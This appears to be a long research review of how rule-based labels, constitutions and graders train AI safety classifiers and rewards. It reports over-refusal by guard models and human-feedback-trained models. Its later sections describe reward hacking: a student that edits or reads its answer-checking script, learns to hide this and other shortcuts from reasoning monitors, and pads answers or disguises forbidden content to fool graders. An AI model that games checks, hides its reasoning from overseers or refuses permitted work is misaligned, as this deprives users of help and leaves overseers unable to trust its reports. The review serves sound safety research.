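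A keyword rule falls between these cases. Its verdict depends only on whether the keyword is in the input, but the student has to learn which word matters. This is easier for some students than others. The bag-of-words model found the two words immediately, while the SentenceBERT student had to work with a representation that mixes each word with the meaning of the whole review.

A student's strength alone does not protect it from its teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training for too long on the teacher's labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) argues that strong models overfit wrong labels because of their greater capacity to fit data. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and recovered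 up to 100% of the performance gap for some models on mathematical benchmarks, but it does so by changing the training data rather than relying on the student to correct for errors in it.

### How much of the gain depends on clean labels

Many successful experiments in weak supervision used more true labels than they appeared to. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers often trained models on rule-made labels but used thousands of carefully labelled examples to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training. They repeated the experiments with five training methods on eight English-language datasets, training the small pretrained model RoBERTa each time.

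Every method outperformed the rules when its settings were chosen using clean examples. When the settings were chosen using rule-labelled examples, the methods barely outperformed the rules and did no better than with random settings. The OpenAI experiments had a similar problem with deciding when to stop training, because a student that is starting to copy the rule scores better and better when it is graded against the rule's labels.

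Zhu and colleagues then trained students on the clean examples alone, ignoring the rules. With ten examples per class, this beat one of the best weak-supervision methods on three of four text classification tasks. With fewer than five per class, the weak-supervision method still did better. Picking out names in text took more clean data, from 50 sentences on one dataset to 400 on another, although 400 sentences were only 0.3% of the rule-labelled data.

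Students can correct a rule's mistakes without clean labels. Lang and colleagues used none to train or select their SentenceBERT student, and it still corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. However, they trained only a linear layer, so the student was less able to fit the rule's errors than a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. The comparison with direct training may also favour clean labels less in safety work. Ten examples are probably enough to illustrate "positive review", but a harmful-content policy may have dozens of categories, and ten harmful prompts would leave most of them without an example.

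Zhu and colleagues also found that pretrained language models tended to learn broader linguistic patterns from rule-made labels rather than the shallow rules themselves. Further training on examples that contradicted the rules reduced the remaining bias. The preference for broader patterns fits the difference between the SentenceBERT and bag-of-words students, but the experiments with length and with stated verdicts show that a sufficiently easy pattern can override it.

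More recent theory explains why clean labels are hard to do without. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs and teacher labels, and therefore the same students, but different hidden true answers. A student trained on the first teacher's labels is worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two situations, however much there is, so any procedure that uses no true labels will misjudge whether the student is better or worse at least half the time in one of them. The proof covers only the paper's linear students, but in general, if two explanations predict the same observations, a developer cannot choose between them without checking some of the true answers.

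### Training on fewer of the rules' labels

Developers can also train the student on only some of the rule-labelled data, so that it has fewer labels to copy. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found that this usually improved the student's performance.

Their method scores each input by how well its pseudolabel matches those of similar inputs. It uses a pretrained model to find the input's 20 nearest neighbours among the labelled inputs. It then adds up the neighbours whose pseudolabels differ from the input's, giving closer neighbours more weight, and compares the total with what random labels would produce. This score, called the cut statistic, requires no true labels. The developer keeps the best-scoring fraction of inputs and discards the rest.

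The researchers tried this with seven text datasets, five label models and two student models, or 70 combinations. Selection improved the student's accuracy in 61 of them. The average gain was 3.65 percentage points, and the largest was 19, on a task of identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. They used clean examples to choose the fraction to keep, but about 100 worked nearly as well as the full set. Always keeping 60%, which requires no clean examples, gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

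Relabelling suspicious inputs to match their neighbours, instead of discarding them, mostly failed to help in Lang and colleagues' experiments. If the rules are wrong about most of the difficult cases in some region, relabelling will replace the few correct labels there with wrong ones. Discarding inputs at least doesn't add wrong labels.

The same weakness limits the selection method. It finds labels that disagree with those of similar examples, so it should work well on a lone mistake among correct labels. But if a rule flags every question about killing computer processes, those questions will be each other's nearest neighbours, and their wrong labels will agree, so they would get good scores and stay in the training data. A representation that places them next to questions about stopping or closing programs would expose the conflict, so its quality also matters. On the film reviews, replacing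 a general-purpose representation with one trained on a different sentiment dataset raised the student's accuracy from about 82% to 87%.

Selection can also remove the examples that the student most needs. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* warns that filtering out wrong labels can leave poorer questions behind, so the student generalises badly to hard ones. For a safety policy, the hard cases are often near the boundary between permitted and forbidden content, where labels are least consistent. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on reasoning about biology, selects high-value examples from noisy labels based on where they lie relative to the decision boundary.

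### When the teacher and the data share a bias

The student is less likely to see inputs that contradict the rule's mistakes if the training data are biased in the same direction. For example, a developer might collect prompts from an old moderation queue that contains only prompts with violent words. The data would then lack the questions about stopping or closing a program that could have corrected the rule.

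*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies this problem when the teacher and the unlabelled data both contain misleading patterns. Its example is medical labels biased towards certain patients or imaging devices. The paper proposes training the student on the teacher's labels, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about. This makes sense if the student is unsure where the teacher was misled. But a student that has thoroughly learned to flag the word "kill" may be just as confident about the Python question as about a real threat.

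More data may not correct bias in the labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting in which the student's original training and the teacher's labels are both biased with respect to the new task. Training on the teacher's labels does not give an estimate that gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grow, and mixing the two biased sources generally doesn't either. The result is for an idealised model, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from experiments in which the pretrained student already understands the task well, as most language models do with film reviews.

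Another line of theory tries to predict the student's improvement from how much it disagrees with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises earlier results of this kind as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

where ε is a remainder term. Read on its own, the formula makes disagreement sound like a good thing. Its assumptions do much of the work. The paper points out that such analyses often assume that the student could represent the true answer exactly, and that they ignore the way training makes the student depend on the teacher.

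In the earlier 1,000-prompt illustration, the spreading student disagreed with the rule slightly more often than the correcting student did, so a developer who measured only disagreement would have wrongly preferred the spreading student.

### Conditions that favour correction or copying

How the developer handles prompts that match no rule matters a great deal for a safety filter. The theorems require the rules to label more than half of the covered prompts in each class correctly. A single rule that votes "harmful" on "kill" and otherwise abstains does not meet this requirement, because it mislabels every harmless prompt it covers. The student's training data then contains no harmless prompts labelled "harmless", so the student can't learn the correction. The developer has to add rules that vote "harmless" or get harmless examples elsewhere.

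Labelling every unmatched prompt harmless supplies plenty of harmless examples, but it mislabels the threats that the rule misses. The rule in the illustration was wrong on 40% of harmful prompts and just under 4% of harmless ones, so correction was at least possible for both classes. If it had missed 120 of the 200 harmful prompts instead of 80, its error rate on them would have been 60%. The theorem would no longer apply, and a student that fitted the labels well would let most harmful prompts through, even though the rule's overall accuracy would still be 85%.

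Leaving the unmatched prompts out of training avoids those wrong labels but relies on coverage expansion to handle those prompts. The film reviews are encouraging, since the SentenceBERT student was right about most of the 94% that the rule never labelled. They are also a fairly easy case, because positive and negative reviews differ in many ways besides the two keywords, and a pretrained model recognises most of those differences. A veiled threat, however, may have little in common with the explicit threats that a keyword rule covers.

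Where a rule's mistakes fall among similar prompts matters as well as how many there are. The Python question has many close paraphrases without the word "kill", and if the default label for unmatched prompts is "harmless", those paraphrases are labeled correctly. To copy the rule, a student that responds to meaning would have to treat near-identical questions differently. Most paraphrases of a veiled threat are also veiled, so the same default gives them all the same wrong label. Training would push a student to correct them only if it places them near explicit threats. Students would therefore probably correct a keyword rule's false flags more readily than its missed threats, which is less reassuring than the reverse. This prediction extrapolates from experiments on film reviews and similar tasks, which did not test safety rules.

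Whether a model corrects a rule's labels or copies them can depend on the type of model and how long it is trained. A small classifier that works from word counts can fit a keyword rule perfectly, so training won't push it to learn anything else. A pretrained model is more likely to learn the broader pattern first, but it may also learn the rule's mistakes if training continues. The developer needs some independently labelled prompts to notice when that starts, and a random sample of traffic may contain hardly any of the rare harmful requests that the rule mislabels.

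## Training on examples written from a constitution

Ordinary traffic contains few harmful requests, so a developer can have a language model write training examples from a constitution. The constitution entry used to generate each example determines its label.

The approach goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which used a short list of written principles in place of human labels for harmful content. A chat model answered harmful requests, criticised and rewrote its answers according to a principle, and was then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used a principle to pick the better of two answers, and its choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles guided the answers and the comparisons but not the choice of requests. Later systems also use a constitution to generate the requests, so harms missing from the constitution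 are also missing from the training data.

### From categories to training data

Sharma and colleagues built guard models to stop a chat model from helping people make chemical weapons. The harmful side of their constitution covers acquiring, producing and deploying chemicals that an international treaty restricts. The harmless side is much longer and includes topics such as the chemistry of cooking. It also includes some crimes, such as making a fake ID, because the guard models' only job is to detect chemical weapons. This gap in coverage is deliberate, and other safeguards have to fill it.

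A language model not trained to refuse writes requests based on the entries, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and changing the instructions around them, without changing their meaning. They add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune one classifier on prompts and another on responses.

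Generating more examples from a constitution makes a classifier less brittle, but it doesn't fill gaps in the constitution. Suppose a constitution has 50 entries, a model writes 200 prompts for each, and every prompt gets nine paraphrases or translations. That makes 100,000 examples, but they cover only 50 kinds of content.

The training examples can also miss part of a category that the constitution covers. A model asked to write threats of violence may produce mostly explicit ones and leave out veiled threats. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a family of open guard models from Astroware AI, warns that a coarse instruction produces only a few typical kinds of example. Generated prompts also tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, so the developers gave the generator real prompts to imitate in length and tone.

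Stock phrases in generated examples could also make a classifier brittle in ways the rules are not. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found that 33.6% of the system prompts in one of their generated datasets opened with the label "Deployment context:". They cut this and similar phrases to under 1% of the examples. If such a phrase appeared mainly in harmful examples, a classifier could learn to detect the phrase instead of the harm.

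Filters can remove a whole category of training examples. When HaloGuard's developers translated their examples into other languages, they used a model to check that each harmful prompt kept its meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review and a separate refusal check found accurate. Keeping the checker would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples, so the developers switched it off for Amharic and several other African languages.

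*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual process by inferring a constitution from people's choices between pairs of responses. By default, the method drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data. This is a reasonable way to keep the list general, but a developer who used such a list as seed rules would probably have no rules for rare, serious harms.

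### The list of permitted content

The first version of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They had tuned this prototype to resist attacks and accepted the high refusal rate. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it used a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is a fairer comparison with the original 44%.

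The improved method had a longer list of permitted content, but it also used recalibrated thresholds, more training data, more kinds of paraphrase and translation, and a different base model. The longer list alone may therefore not explain the fall in refusals.

One experiment isolates the effect of the constitution's harmless entries. The researchers retrained the later classifiers without the examples generated from those entries, but kept the general pool of harmless conversations. Under the same limits on false positives, including the examples improved attack detection by more than 40%.

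This experiment measured how many attacks the classifiers caught, not how many harmless requests they refused, but the two rates are connected. A classifier scores each conversation and blocks those above a threshold. If it can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks get through. A missing entry on the permitted side can therefore cause missed threats as well as false flags. Removing any one of the list's three parts (harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harms outside chemistry) made the classifiers worse.

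The later version still had trouble near the boundary between allowed and prohibited requests. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the chat model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions.

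Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry, since larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. The list may also have contributed, because many of its chemistry entries concern household products, industry or high-school lessons, and few resemble graduate exam questions.

### Attacks the classifiers had not seen

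To test the later classifiers, the researchers assembled attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. They set aside 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. The system with classifiers blocked 95% of these, while the chat model without them blocked 14%. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned more than the particular variations in their training set.

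However, this result concerns only new ways of asking. All ten questions were about chemical weapons, which the constitution covers, so the test does not show how the classifiers would handle a dangerous topic that the constitution left out. Protection can also be uneven within the covered topics. When outsiders tried to break the prototype for cash rewards, none of their reports contained substantial answers to all ten of the prototype's test questions. But more than 30 reports contained one for the easiest question, and only four for the hardest.

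Some false flags come from rules that the developers made broad on purpose. The classifiers flag any conversation in which a user tries to teach the chat model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because coded text could conceal dangerous information. A classifier that had learned this rule correctly might well block a teacher who wanted help with a code-breaking puzzle.

Other false flags came from the training data. The researchers had a language model generate attacks, and at first they trained on every attack that drew a harmful response. The resulting classifiers refused too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks had not drawn an answer to their intended question, which added noise to the harmful examples. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers resembled those of an unguarded model. They also added a similar number of harmless questions about the same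 subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

The later version left out the automatic attacks because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the constitution's harmful categories and made the labels less reliable.

### The production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor that Anthropic built for production. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Most of the apparent drop from 0.38% seems to have come from something other than the new design, because the researchers also rebuilt the previous generation with updated settings and measured its refusal rate at 0.073%.

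The successor also fixed a blind spot that was not in the constitution. The earlier output classifier read responses without the prompts, so it could miss harmful responses that look innocent on their own. Letting a classifier read both together cut the rate of serious failures found in testing by about half, but the counts were small. Testers found 13 such failures in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 to the newer one.

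The production system combines a fine-tuned language model with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity. Both learned from the same kind of constitution-based data, but their scores on attacks were less alike than those of two fine-tuned language models. In a test on recorded attacks, the combination let fewer through than either did alone. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

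At least some of each classifier's errors were therefore its own and did not come from the shared training data. Combining classifiers can reduce such errors, but it is much less likely to help with a category that the constitution omits, because neither classifier would have seen examples of it.

### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones

*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses gaps with a far more detailed constitution of 2,940 subcategories, including 524 on purely harmless subjects such as education and programming. The developers also wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each harmful subcategory. For instance, the counterpart to committing arson is investigating a fire, and prompts about either may mention accelerants and ignition points.

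The generator writes prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that share much of their vocabulary but differ in purpose. A guard that flagged every mention of "accelerant" would wrongly flag the harmless prompt in any pair where both prompts use the word. Training on these pairs therefore penalises reliance on keywords alone, which is how a keyword rule works. The developers also added role-play and unusual formatting to both kinds of prompt so that the guard would not treat these features in themselves as signs of harm.

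Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. It had a higher average score than any other open guard model in the comparison, including one more than 30 times its size. The guards differ in base model, training data and method, so the comparison does not show how much the pairs contributed. HaloGuard may also have benefited from familiarity with four of the seven benchmarks, because its generator imitated prompts from their separate training sets.

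The developers reviewed 1,420 of the errors from two rounds of testing and judged that 77% of the guard's remaining misses were harmless prompts mislabeled in the benchmarks. They attributed only 3% of its false flags to benchmark errors. Correcting the labels reduced the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of the corrections are easy to accept, such as relabelling "Tell me a joke about men" as harmless. Others are more debatable. For example, the reviewers cleared a Spanish query about how to "stalk" Facebook photos, on the grounds that the photos were public.

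The larger problem is that the reviewers judged the errors against HaloGuard's own constitution. If the constitution wrongly permits something, the reviewers count the guard's failure to flag it as the benchmark's mistake. The 9.5% figure includes the benchmarks' labelling errors, but it is the better guide to inherited blind spots because the labels came from outside HaloGuard.

The constitution has at least one known omission. It covers requests for harmful help but not abuse itself, so a message containing only an insult scores close to zero. The developers consider this correct for the guard's purpose and plan to add categories for toxic speech later. The current version would let a lot of abuse through if someone used it to moderate messages between people.

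HaloGuard also developed a fault that did not come from its rules. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmless prompts too, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16–23% in the other non-English groups tested.

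The developers blame the guard's weaker results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages on thin training coverage, including a low share of harmful examples. That low share can't fully explain the results, because harmful prompts made up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did much better. Lost translations may have contributed, since the translation models refused some of the harmful prompts. A model five times larger still flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in both the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

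### Broad principles and specific rules

All of these guard models depend on someone listing the right categories. A chat model might need fewer categories if it could infer from general principles how to behave in cases nobody listed.

Lowet and Kurzeja studied this using Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character that Anthropic wants the model to have. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that tested them, and wrote roughly 18,000 documents. Most were stories about AI characters, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advised someone facing a dilemma. None contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around a model's safeguards.

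For comparison, the researchers made a second set of documents in almost the same way from a handbook on careful work, which covered subjects such as thoroughness and mistakes but not ethics or AI. They trained small add-ons, called adapters, on each set and attached them to a Qwen chat model with four billion parameters. If both kinds of adapter had made the model safer, the cause might have been the documents' style rather than their values.

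Four kinds of single-message attack succeeded against the unmodified model 24% to 56% of the time. The most effective type of constitution adapter brought all four rates below 10%. Adapters of the same type trained on the handbook documents made three of the four attacks more successful. The constitution's content therefore mattered, and it helped against attacks that did not resemble the stories.

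Attacks spread over several messages were harder to stop. The two tested succeeded at least 95% of the time against the unmodified model, and the constitution adapters lowered this by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, which removes effects common to both sets of documents, increased the reduction to about 30 points, but most attempts still succeeded.

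The subtracted adapters also raised refusal rates on tests of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Training without harmful requests did not prevent over-refusal, so broad principles can produce false positives too. The experiments used small models, and the results for three other model families were generally weaker and more variable.

This is evidence that a model can apply broad principles beyond its training examples. Because the comparison was with value-neutral text, it does not show that broad principles leave fewer gaps than specific rules would. The researchers had first trained adapters on refused harmful requests and successful attacks, and those adapters generalised poorly to new attacks. This suggests that examples of good conduct are better training data than examples of known attacks, although the two kinds of data differed in much more than breadth.

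Lowet and Kurzeja cite other work from 2026 that also supports teaching principles through documents. According to their summary, *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, found that descriptions of well-behaved AI systems improved a model's alignment even when developers added them during its initial training. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, and *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, found that documents based on a specification or constitution improved how later alignment training generalised.

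With a broad document, however, the generator determines much of what the student is trained on. To produce the advice conversations, Lowet and Kurzeja gave their generator a description of the behaviour to counteract, an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. The principles the generator extracted therefore mostly concerned honesty, human oversight and self-interest. Other parts of the constitution may have had little influence on this portion of the data. Of the 4,000 advice conversations planned, 1,960 remained after drafting and filtering.

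Such gaps are easier to find when the rules are specific. HaloGuard's developers can count the examples in each subcategory and trace an error to a particular subcategory. A developer who trains on stories about good character has no comparable list to check, and may discover a gap only from the finished model's behaviour.

Guard models also need more specific boundaries than general principles provide. A chemical-weapons classifier should let requests for fake IDs through, but that doesn't follow from "Avoid serious harm." Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked better when trained from a model without safety training than from one already trained to be harmless. They suggest that the earlier training conflicted with the constitution's narrower definition of harm. For example, a model that had learned to treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous would have to unlearn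 part of that to follow a more specific rule.

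## Using rules as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer uses the rules to score responses that the student writes during training, whereas labelled prompts and generated examples exist before training starts. The student's behaviour therefore determines how often a fault in the rules affects its scores.

### From a policy to a score

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI began with two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Some categories cover harmless requests near the boundary, such as asking the model to classify a hateful text. The behaviour policy gives each category a type of response. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks about harming themselves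 gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. Boundary requests get a normal answer.

Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology". A grader answers yes or no for each one, and the reward uses the probability it assigns to "yes". They observed that language models judged single statements like these more accurately than they applied a long policy all at once.

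Ranking rules set out which combinations of propositions are better. When a request calls for a hard refusal, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above forbidden content. A language model wrote four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. The researchers then fitted weights that put each set of four in the right order when added to the ordinary reward:

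total reward = ordinary reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the grader's probability for one proposition and each *w* is its weight. The sum also includes five broader classes, such as "ideal", whose probabilities combine those of several propositions. The ordinary reward comes from a reward model trained only on people's judgments of helpfulness. The fitting penalises any pair in which the better response doesn't score at least one point higher. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

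The example below uses four propositions, with invented weights and scores. The request is "How can I kill my neighbour?", which calls for a hard refusal.

| Response | Ordinary reward | Apologises (+1) | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−2) | Forbidden content (−4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
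| Plain instructions | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Apology and refusal, then instructions disguised as a story | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

The ordinary reward alone would favour the plain instructions, but the rules correct this. The last response gets the highest total because the grader mostly misses the forbidden content in the story. A student trained on these scores would learn to break the rule against forbidden content, even though nothing is wrong with the rule itself.

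### How optimisation finds a blind spot

Suppose the student writes the disguised instructions once in every 1,000 responses and the polite refusal the rest of the time. The student might learn nothing from such a rare error in a fixed set of labelled responses. But in reinforcement learning, that response gets a higher score than the refusals, so the student becomes more likely to write it again, and each repetition gets the same high score.

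A standard version of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The disguised instructions score 0.7 points higher than the polite refusal. If β is 0.1, their odds grow by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, and their share rises from one response in 1,000 to slightly more than half. If β is 0.2, the factor is 33, and their share rises only to about 3%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows why a fault's frequency in ordinary data poorly predicts the harm it can do as part of a reward.

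The method works because the same process can amplify a rare good response. It only amplifies responses that the student writes, so a blind spot in the rules does no harm until the student happens to write a response that exploits it.

### What the rule-based rewards achieved

Mu and colleagues fine-tuned a model comparable in size to GPT-4 on the ideal responses, then trained it with the combined reward. They compared it with a helpful-only model, which had no safety data, and with a model trained on human feedback, for which experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then judged all three models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one.

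| Training | Free of forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained on human feedback was the safest of the three but had the lowest combined score because it refused so many harmless requests. One was a question about stealing a base in baseball, so a model can also learn something like a keyword rule from human ratings.

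The rule-trained model leads the helpful-only model by 1.3 points, not much more than the statistical uncertainty. However, only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2, a guard model from outside OpenAI, rated 95% of the rule-trained model's responses safe, compared with 86% for the helpful-only model and 99% for the model trained on human feedback.

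### How the graders' mistakes reached the student

The four graders' accuracy on the 518 hand-labelled responses ranged from 44% to 94%, and this affected what the students learned. Mu and colleagues measured how often each grader's reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. For harmless requests, the rate was 33% with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest. For hard refusals, it was 5% and 0.3%. The small graders were much worse at recognising a good answer to a harmless request than a good refusal. Students trained with them were about as safe as the others but refused many more harmless requests.

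Another kind of error came from assigning the wrong rule. An automatic classifier decided which type of response each training prompt called for. Human annotators agreed with 85% of its "answer" labels and 90% of its "hard refusal" labels. Where they disagreed, the reward may have penalised correct behaviour. The finished model refused only 3% of harmless requests in the human evaluation, so it apparently didn't copy most of these errors. However, the test prompts were different, and some of the human labels may have been wrong.

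OpenAI's automated tests would have missed some inherited faults because they used the same propositions and graders as training, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be correlated. The human evaluation avoids this problem, but the evaluators knew the two policies well and judged responses by them, so a harm missing from the policies would probably not have counted against the model.

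The policies had gaps because the researchers wrote only a simplified example covering four areas. When a harmful request falls outside those areas, only the ordinary reward remains. In the researchers' tests, that reward did not separate ideal refusals from forbidden content, so the model being trained could learn to help with such requests.

### Whether direct scoring preserves more detail

A more common approach is to have people or a model apply the rules to pairs of responses, then train a reward model on their choices. Mu and colleagues argue that this can lose details of the rules, and that scoring responses directly against the rules avoids the problem.

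Their main evidence is a failed run with human feedback. The first model they trained this way refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The annotators had instructions to collect varied responses, but only a third of the harmless prompts had an example of a bad refusal. Good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one in the safety data, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added a bad refusal to every harmless prompt and retrained the model. The table above shows the corrected version.

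The failure shows that a reward model can fail to learn an instruction that the annotators had read. It doesn't show that direct scoring was the remedy, because adding the missing examples also fixed the worst of the problem. The experiments also changed two things at once, replacing human ratings with a grader's and skipping the reward model trained on them. A fairer test would train a reward model on the rules' rankings, but none of the runs did this. Those rankings include flawed responses to every prompt, so they might have avoided the imbalance.

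A reward model trained on rule-made labels might also correct some of the rules' mistakes, as the film-review classifier did. With direct scoring, every mistake the grader makes goes straight into the reward. But direct scoring is easier to repair. A developer who finds a bad proposition can rewrite the grader's instructions and immediately rescore everything, whereas fixing faulty human ratings may require collecting them again.

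### When the score rises and quality falls

More recent work tests the effects of prolonged training against written criteria. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of them that a grader considers satisfied. Most of the experiments use medical and scientific questions, where developers have no exact answer to check against.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly old model, as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model being trained on questions from outside the training set and scored its answers with both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.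 On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Strictness alone can't explain why the stronger judge's score fell as the other judge's rose, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's own errors might have changed as the student's style did. They also found that the student's answers had become more alike and more formulaic. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so a student that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears, regardless of what the answer contains.

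Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that a grader newly marked as met by its student, and counted a credit as false if all three of their frontier judges rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The grader gave false credit in three ways, about equally often: it accepted part of a criterion that had several parts, something the response only implied, or a related topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders. The students seem to have found more instances of mistakes the grader already made, so a developer could look for these mistakes before training starts.

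Even with the strong grader, the model being trained could exploit gaps in the rubric. In the medical run, judges who weren't given the criteria preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only about 9% to errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this weighting rewards padding, because a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but not all the ways the answer could mislead, though their evidence for this mechanism is a correlation.

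OpenAI's safety rules give a student less reason to add text. Of the 15 propositions used to rank hard refusals, two require something to be present and twelve forbid something. But soft refusals have more requirements, such as an empathetic apology and encouragement to seek help, which a stock paragraph could satisfy without responding to the person.

### Answer checkers and penalties on words

A script can often check whether the answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. The check requires no interpretation, but the model being trained may find a way to pass it without solving the problem.

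In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, the student could open and edit the script that checked its answers. The researchers altered the target answers so that no honest solution would pass. To earn the reward, the student had to read the expected answer from the script or rewrite the script to accept anything. This set-up forces the student to cheat, so it can't show how often a model would cheat by choice. The researchers were testing the effect of a second rule.

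In one version, that rule penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the text shown to the user. The student typically began to write "answer" instead in its private reasoning. In another version, a language model penalised any visible mention of reading the script. The student's reasoning mentioned the script early in training, but later the student attempted the problem again without mentioning it. Both penalties changed the reasoning even though they applied only to the visible text, and neither discouraged reading the script.

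A training run at Google had a similar effect. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning.

During the run, words associated with shortcuts (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, so making the reward depend on it probably caused the drop in mentions. That comparison covers only mentions, and the increase in shortcuts may have had another cause.

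A grader that reads the model's reasoning can most easily catch the shortcuts the model admits to. Its blind spot is shortcuts the model takes without mentioning them, and training shifted the model towards these. To a developer who monitored only the reasoning, the problem would have appeared to shrink.

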